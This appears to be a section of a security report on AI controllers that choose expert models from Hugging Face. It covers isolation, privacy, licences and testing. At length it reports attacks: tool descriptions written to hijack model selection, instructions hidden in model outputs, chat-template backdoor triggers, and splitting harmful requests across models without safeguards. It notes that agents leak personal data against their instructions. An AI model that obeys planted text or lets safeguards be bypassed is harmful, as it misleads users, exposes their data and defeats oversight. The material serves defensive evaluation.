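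Isolating the expert model isn't enough if the controller can run commands elsewhere. In the timdedid attack, the model only had to return text that led an agent to act. The controller's command tool therefore needs the same limits as the expert model.

To test the isolation, an evaluator can put a fake password in a file outside the environment, then run a harmless program inside it that tries to read the file and connect to a website. Both attempts should fail. The evaluator should repeat the test after every software update, since one changed setting could reopen the connection.

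### Remote endpoints and privacy

A remote endpoint runs the model on someone else's computer, so a harmful model file can't directly infect the user's machine. But the user has to send the invoice, photograph or recording to the endpoint's provider. Even a provider that protects its own computers may keep the user's data longer than the user wants.

It may not be obvious who receives the data. Hugging Face's routing can switch providers, so two photographs from one request could go to different companies unless the call names a provider. With Dynamic Spaces, the recipient could be any developer whose Space matches the assistant's search, and that developer writes the code that handles the file.

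Using a Space still leaves some risk to the user's computer. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported that 3,501 Spaces promoted fake game cheats and that one installer contained password-stealing software. An assistant that found such a Space could pass its download link to the user.

A clinic that wants to send scans to an endpoint needs suitable terms with every company that receives them. Hugging Face offers data-processing agreements under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, through an Enterprise plan (*Security*). An agreement with Hugging Face may not cover an outside provider or a Space's developer, so the clinic would need to check each one. For the most sensitive files, it is simpler to allow only local models.

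The program should enforce such rules itself. It can mark a file as private and block any call that would send the file to an unapproved address. The mark also has to apply to anything made from the file, such as a transcript of a private recording or a summary of that transcript. An evaluator can test this with made-up patient records by checking whether any part of them appears in calls that leave the organisation, including calls to the controller if it runs outside it.

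### Licences

A model can be safe and private to use but have a licence that doesn't allow the user's purpose. Some licences forbid commercial use, and others require users to credit the publisher. A plan that uses several models has to meet the terms of all of them. If a shop uses one model to remove the background from a photograph and another to draw a new background, both models' licences must allow commercial use.

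A program can remove models with unsuitable licences before the candidate list reaches the controller, which is more reliable than depending on the controller to apply the rules. But the licence on a model card may be missing or wrong, because the publisher supplies it. A model built from another may also be subject to the original's licence terms, even if they aren't on its own card. For commercial work, the cautious rule is to exclude models with no stated licence and have a person check the rest before they go on the approved list.

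Using a model through a remote endpoint means following the provider's terms as well as the model's licence. An evaluator can record both for every call and report how many successful requests used only models and services whose licences and terms allowed the intended use. A system that satisfies 70% of requests is less useful to a business that can legally use only 50% of the results.

### Measuring the cost of an approved list

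An approved list can lower the success rate if it has no model for a task or if its model is worse than another on the hub. In Kahana and colleagues' tests of Llama models, limiting a controller to official releases would have lowered accuracy by at least 3.4 percentage points.

To measure the total loss, an evaluator can run the same requests with the full catalogue and with the approved list, keeping the controller and everything else the same. The full-catalogue run needs strict isolation because it may include harmful models. Here are invented results for 200 requests:

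| | Approved list succeeds | Approved list fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue succeeds | 108 | 22 |
| Full catalogue fails | 8 | 62 |

The success rate is 65% with the full catalogue and 58% with the approved list, a loss of 7 points. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the list probably lowers the success rate, but the true loss could be from 2 to 12 points. The eight requests that succeeded only with the approved list may have done so by chance, or because the list kept the controller from choosing a bad model.

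The reviewer can use the 22 requests in the top-right cell to improve the list. Suppose 15 failed because the list had no model for a task, and nine of those needed speech recognition in the same language. Approving one good speech model could recover up to nine requests, or 4.5 points. If the other seven failed because the approved models were less accurate, the reviewer could compare those models with the ones that worked in the full catalogue.

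The evaluator can also quickly check the list without running any models, by counting how many planned tasks have at least one approved candidate. If 95% do, and gaps in the list are independent, all four tasks in a four-task plan would be covered only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Requests that need many tasks would therefore be the most likely to hit a gap, even when the list looks nearly complete.

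The success rate doesn't measure the harm that the list prevents. A company whose controller can access customer records may reasonably accept a 7-point loss, but someone making pictures on an isolated machine with no private data has less reason to. The loss may grow as better models appear on the hub, so it needs measuring again whenever the list is reviewed.

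## Testing whether descriptions and outputs can mislead the controller

A model whose files contain no harmful code can still do harm through text. Its publisher can describe it in a way that makes a controller choose it over better models. Its output can include instructions that the controller follows, or be wrong only when a request contains a certain phrase. If a model refuses almost nothing, the controller can also pass it requests that the controller itself would refuse. Ordinary file scanners aren't built to find these problems, so the evaluator has to test how the controller responds to them.

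### Descriptions written to be chosen

Most research on misleading descriptions has used tools, such as weather services and database functions, instead of hub models. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added one false entry to each of two tool collections, one with 199 genuine tools and the other with 9,650, and measured how often a language model picked it. For each request, a search program found the five closest matches and the language model chose among them. Shi and colleagues prepared the false descriptions on a stand-in system, without access to the one they were attacking.

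They called the attack ToolHijacker and tested it on 14 tasks, each worded in 100 ways. Eight language models from 2023 and 2024 picked the planted tool for 70% to 100% of requests. Before the attack, GPT-4o picked a suitable tool at least 98% of the time. Afterwards, it picked the planted one for up to 96% of requests with the small collection and 85% with the large one. Descriptions that simply ordered GPT-4o to choose the tool worked at most 32% of the time, mainly because the search rarely returned them.

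A tool's description can mislead the controller without containing an order. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave planted tools ordinary-looking names and descriptions in ten simulated jobs, such as managing investments. When the attacker knew the job and its tools, four language models called the planted tool in 81% to 95% of cases. Without that knowledge, the rate was still 83% for Gemma-3 27B but only 23% for GPT-4o-mini. The planted tools also requested personal details, which the models usually supplied despite instructions to keep them private. In the attacks tailored to the job, the models still completed between 86% and almost 100% of the tasks, so an evaluator measuring only task success would have seen little wrong.

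Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, compared these attacks with a newer one of their own, TSA, and with GAPMA, which rewrites descriptions in the style of advertising. The table shows how often two newer language models picked the planted tool:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| GAPMA | 36.17% | 24.82% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67.38% | 73.76% |
| ToolHijacker | 80.85% | 71.63% |
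| TSA | 92.13% | 75.18% |

The planted tool imitated one genuine tool, so a language model choosing between those two at random would pick it about half the time. GAPMA's rates are therefore no evidence that its descriptions helped. TSA's descriptions clearly did help, even when more than one genuine tool could do the job. With three such tools available, the model still chose the planted one in 75.88% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance. Offering more tools overall reduced the effect only a little. With Llama-3.3-70B, TSA's rate fell from 88.65% with ten tools to 80.14% with twenty.

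### From tools to hub models

These results apply most directly to Spaces. With Dynamic Spaces on, an assistant searches by meaning and chooses from developers' descriptions, much as in Shi and colleagues' test. HuggingR4 also searches by meaning, but a language model shortens the model cards first, which might remove some persuasive wording.

HuggingGPT would be harder to mislead with a description alone, because an attacker would first have to get a model among the most downloaded for its task type, and would then have only 100 characters for the description. Short descriptions do seem to help, as *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) reports that a length limit cut one attack's success from 81.2% to 31%. That attack also had to make the language model enter a value the attacker chose, so the limit might have less effect on an attack that only tries to influence which tool is chosen.

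Work on agent cards comes closer to model cards. An agent card is a description that an AI agent publishes so that other agents can find and use it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) classifies the ways to manipulate these cards, which include biasing which agent is chosen, hiding instructions in the card and misstating what the agent can do. A model's publisher could do the same with a model card. The tool studies didn't test model cards, so it is unknown how often such manipulation would succeed.

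Attackers can also inflate a model's popularity. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), somebody almost certainly did this for the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Downloads are easier to inflate than likes, because a like requires an account, while a script can download a model repeatedly. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), bots and repeated downloads distort the counts of small models most, and many expert models are small.

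Comparing downloads with likes isn't a reliable check. *Learning From the Best* found a correlation of only 0.36 between them, so many legitimate models must have many of one and few of the other. A sudden jump in downloads is more suspicious. The fake Privacy Filter gained its downloads in less than a day, so a controller that ranked models by last month's download counts would not have listed it. But this ranking would delay good new models by a month.

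### Planting a marked entry

An evaluator can test how easily a description misleads a particular controller by planting an entry in a private copy of the catalogue. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple version of this test. The researchers added an altered copy of a flight-booking agent's card, sent 106 booking requests, and checked the chosen agent's address to see whether the language model had picked the copy. They changed one feature at a time, such as the length of the name or the tone of the description.

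For a hub controller, the evaluator can copy the entry of a good model under a new name and connect it to the same model. The user's result is then the same whichever entry the controller picks. The order of the candidates should vary, in case the controller favours the top of the list. Here are invented results for 200 requests with five candidates, including the copy:

| Planted entry | Share of requests for which the controller picked it |
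|---|---|
| Exact copy | 21% |
| Copy with a more flattering description | 58% |
| Copy with ten times as many downloads | 33% |

The exact copy is the baseline, and its rate of 21% is close to the 20% expected by chance. Flattery raised the rate by 37 points, and extra downloads raised it by 12. Both increases exceed the margin of error of about 9 points.

The evaluator can then attach the flattering description to a poor model and measure how much accuracy falls. If the controller switches from a model that reads 91% of invoices correctly to one that reads 52%, the description has caused real harm. Switching between equally good models is less worrying, unless the chosen model's publisher receives private data. To test for such leaks, the evaluator can put made-up personal details in the conversation and log what the controller sends to the planted entry.

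If the controller searches the live hub, the evaluator should add the misleading entry to the search results as they arrive, because publishing a misleading model on the hub could affect other people.

### Instructions hidden in outputs

An expert model's output can contain text that looks like an instruction, even if the model isn't malicious. If somebody prints an instruction on an invoice, a text-recognition model that works as intended will copy it out along with the invoice number. According to earlier research reviewed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), language models can't reliably tell such text from genuine instructions.

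How much harm a hidden instruction in a model's output can do depends on when the controller reads that output. HuggingGPT's controller reads the results only after the plan is finished, so the instruction could make it give a false answer or add a link, but could not add a task to that plan. However, the reply then becomes part of the conversation, which the controller reads when it plans the next request. A step-by-step controller is more exposed because it reads each result before deciding what to do next.

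The evaluator can test this with a harmless instruction, such as one to include a certain code word in the reply. A program inserts it into some of the captions, transcripts and other text that expert models return. Running every request with and without the insertion shows how often the controller follows the instruction and whether it still completes the user's task. The evaluator then repeats both runs with a defence switched on. The figures here are invented:

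| | Success rate, ordinary outputs | Success rate, planted instructions | Planted instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 65% | 52% | 30% |
| With the defence | 61% | 59% | 4% |

In this example, the defence loses 4 points on ordinary requests and prevents a loss of 7 when the outputs are hostile. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often hostile outputs occur and what would happen if the controller followed one. A controller that can send emails or delete files may need the defence even if hostile outputs are very rare.

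For some tasks, a program can remove the problem almost entirely. An object detector should return only known labels, positions and scores, so the program can reject anything else. It can't filter captions or transcripts this way, because they may contain any words.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger works normally until a request contains a certain phrase. Fogel and colleagues tested triggers in the chat templates of 18 language models from seven families. When a request contained the phrase, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. They measured no loss of accuracy on requests without it. The altered models also passed Hugging Face's automated scans.

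Fogel and colleagues then tested agents in 3,868 runs on two benchmarks. The altered templates could redirect the agents' use of tools, and none of the benchmarks' defences they tried stopped this. Those defences look for hostile text in what the model receives, but the template adds its text while preparing the prompt. In these tests, the template belonged to the language model controlling the agent, so a clinic that runs its controller locally for privacy should check the controller's template as well as those of its expert models.

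Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a phrase appears in a share p of requests, the chance that at least one of n test requests contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger phrase appears in one request out of 1,000, a test with 200 requests has only an 18% chance of including it. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 requests, and the evaluator would still have to distinguish the resulting error from the model's unintended errors. A common trigger such as "What is", which timdedid's models used, would turn up quickly.

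Comparing templates is more practical. As of April 2026, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 such repositories by late November. Many of these files were converted by other people from a developer's original release, so a program can compare each file's template with the original and send only the differences to a reviewer. Reading whole templates is less reliable because a harmful change may add fewer than ten lines to several hundred.

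This comparison can't detect a trigger that somebody has trained into the weights. A second expert model from an unrelated family might give a different answer and so expose the error, but running two models for every task roughly doubles the computing. The evaluator can test that check without a malicious model, by using a program that replaces a correct result with a wrong one whenever the request contains a chosen harmless phrase, and counting how many of these errors reach the user.

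### Passing on a request that the controller would refuse

Leading language models refuse many harmful requests, but a controller can call models that don't. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined capable models that usually refuse with weaker ones that usually comply. The capable model received only work that looked harmless, so it had nothing to refuse. These are some of their results:

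| Harmful result | Models | Best single model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Scripts for hacking | Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2% | 30% |

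All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4 graded the code and scripts, so the exact values matter less than the gaps. The Mistral row qualifies the most quoted result, the jump from 3% to 43%, because Mistral 7B was already unsafe alone, producing the flawed code in about a quarter of cases.

A hub controller resembles this arrangement in some ways. It normally splits requests among models, and HuggingGPT's task list gives Stable Diffusion v1.5 as its text-to-image example. But the controller usually receives the whole request and can refuse it before making a plan, whereas the capable model in the study never received the overall aim. A user could recreate that situation by sending the parts in separate conversations. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether a controller that receives the whole request would split it up and pass on the harmful part by itself.

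Models without safeguards are easy to find on the hub. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported a July count of more than 6,500, and two other counts are higher. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and March 2026. Only 3,471 of these were original uncensored models, and most of the rest were compressed copies. The three counts used different methods, so the lower July figure doesn't show a decline.

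Even 12,360 repositories are only about 0.4% of the hub, but a controller that searches by description could find one whenever a request calls for a model that never refuses. HuggingGPT's released program is less exposed to this risk on the text tasks that it gives to ChatGPT rather than to a hub model.

#### Testing refusals for the whole system

Testing each model separately would miss most of the cases in the first row of Jones and colleagues' results. The evaluator should give the same harmful requests to the controller alone, to each expert model alone and to the complete system. Suppose the controller alone fulfils 1 of 100 requests, no expert model fulfils more than 4, and the system fulfils 19. Combining the models has then added at least 15 percentage points of risk, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

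Jones and colleagues also had a single model do all the parts of a divided task, which checks whether the division alone is enough to produce the harmful result. It wasn't enough for Llama 2 70B, where the rate of harmful results stayed at about 3%.

The evaluator has to check the system's outputs as well as its reply to the user. HuggingGPT writes its reply after the expert models have finished, so ChatGPT could refuse a request in the reply after a harmful picture has already been saved. For the most dangerous subjects, the evaluator can replace the expert models with stand-ins that only record what they receive. This shows whether the controller would have sent the request to the expert models, without producing anything harmful.

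The test also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question from a security course or a doctor's request to describe a wound, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating such tests for as long as a model is in use, because every new model creates new combinations. For a hub controller, that means testing again whenever the approved list changes.

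### What the defences achieve and cost

Most of the available measurements concern planted descriptions:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter descriptions (*Subverting Tool Arguments*) | Success fell from 81.2% to 31% | Not given |
| A warning in the controller's instructions (Mo and colleagues) | Success fell by 0.1 to 6.6 points when the attacker knew the job, and by 5.6 to 22.3 otherwise | Task completion fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and by 1.2 to 4.8 otherwise |
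| Rewriting the user's request (Mo and colleagues) | Between 5.1 points lower and 2.1 higher when the attacker knew the job | Task completion between 3.1 points lower and 0.3 higher |
| Flagging text that a language model finds improbable (Shi and colleagues) | Missed 85.71% of ToolHijacker's descriptions in one version | Wrongly flagged under 1% of honest descriptions |
| A language model that inspects descriptions (Dai and colleagues) | Caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions but none of TSA's | Not given |

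Shorter descriptions look best here, but they give the controller less information for comparing similar models. A developer who limits their length should retest how well the controller chooses models when the entries are honest.

Training a language model to ignore instructions in its data hasn't solved the problem either. Shi and colleagues tested two such methods, and ToolHijacker still succeeded up to 99.71% of the time against one. Calling tools through MCP offered little protection in Mo and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.3-70B called the planted tool less often under MCP when the attacker didn't know the job (59% instead of 77%), but its task completion fell from 99% to 59%.

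Many assistants ask the user to approve a tool before calling it. This could stop crude attacks but probably not subtle ones. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). TSA's descriptions had an average rank of 4.00, and the genuine ones 4.03.

A stronger approach is to rely less on what publishers write. The developer can restrict the controller to an approved list of models, rewrite the descriptions in a standard form, or choose models by their results on a few test inputs. These methods take more work. None of the studies in the table measured how well they resist planted descriptions, so the developer should repeat the marked-entry test after adopting one.

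The program can exclude models with labels such as "uncensored" to keep harmful requests from reaching models without safeguards. This takes almost no compute, but publishers can leave the label off. It also excludes models with legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". A system for security researchers might need such a model, but a public assistant that makes pictures and recordings probably doesn't.

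### Who could be responsible

Several people or companies may have been able to prevent the same harmful result. Their legal liability depends on the country and the contracts involved, but we can identify what each of them controls.

The controller's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and to treat tool outputs with suspicion. If the controller sees a plainly harmful request and still plans how to carry it out, the developer bears much of the responsibility. The case for holding the developer responsible is weaker if the controller received only a harmless part of the request. As Jones and colleagues point out, even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a harmful output.

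The system builder is best placed to prevent harm from combinations of models. The builder decides which models the controller can call, what data it can send and which actions it can take. The builder can also see the whole run, which the publishers of the expert models cannot. But with Dynamic Spaces, it is possible that nobody has reviewed the whole system, because one company supplies the assistant, Hugging Face supplies the search, a stranger supplies the Space, and the user turns on the option that connects them.

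A publisher who deliberately writes a false description or adds a trigger is responsible for the deception. A publisher who openly offers a model without safeguards is harder to judge. Someone else may have removed the original developer's safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical methods for reducing such risks in downloadable models as immature.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. According to Stokel-Walker, the policy doesn't make clear what happens to models that have only had their safeguards removed. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of the language model GLM-5.3 advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Other models advertised for cyberattacks remained, and Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked about the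 difference. It also removed the fake Privacy Filter after confirming to HiddenLayer that the repository broke its terms. Hugging Face enforces its policy in some cases, but a system builder can't assume that every model still on the hub complies with it.

Removing a model from a hub may also leave copies of it available. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts. Some copies were on other sites, such as Ollama. A controller with a local copy would keep using the model after the hub removed it, so the system builder has to check for removals and delete the copy.
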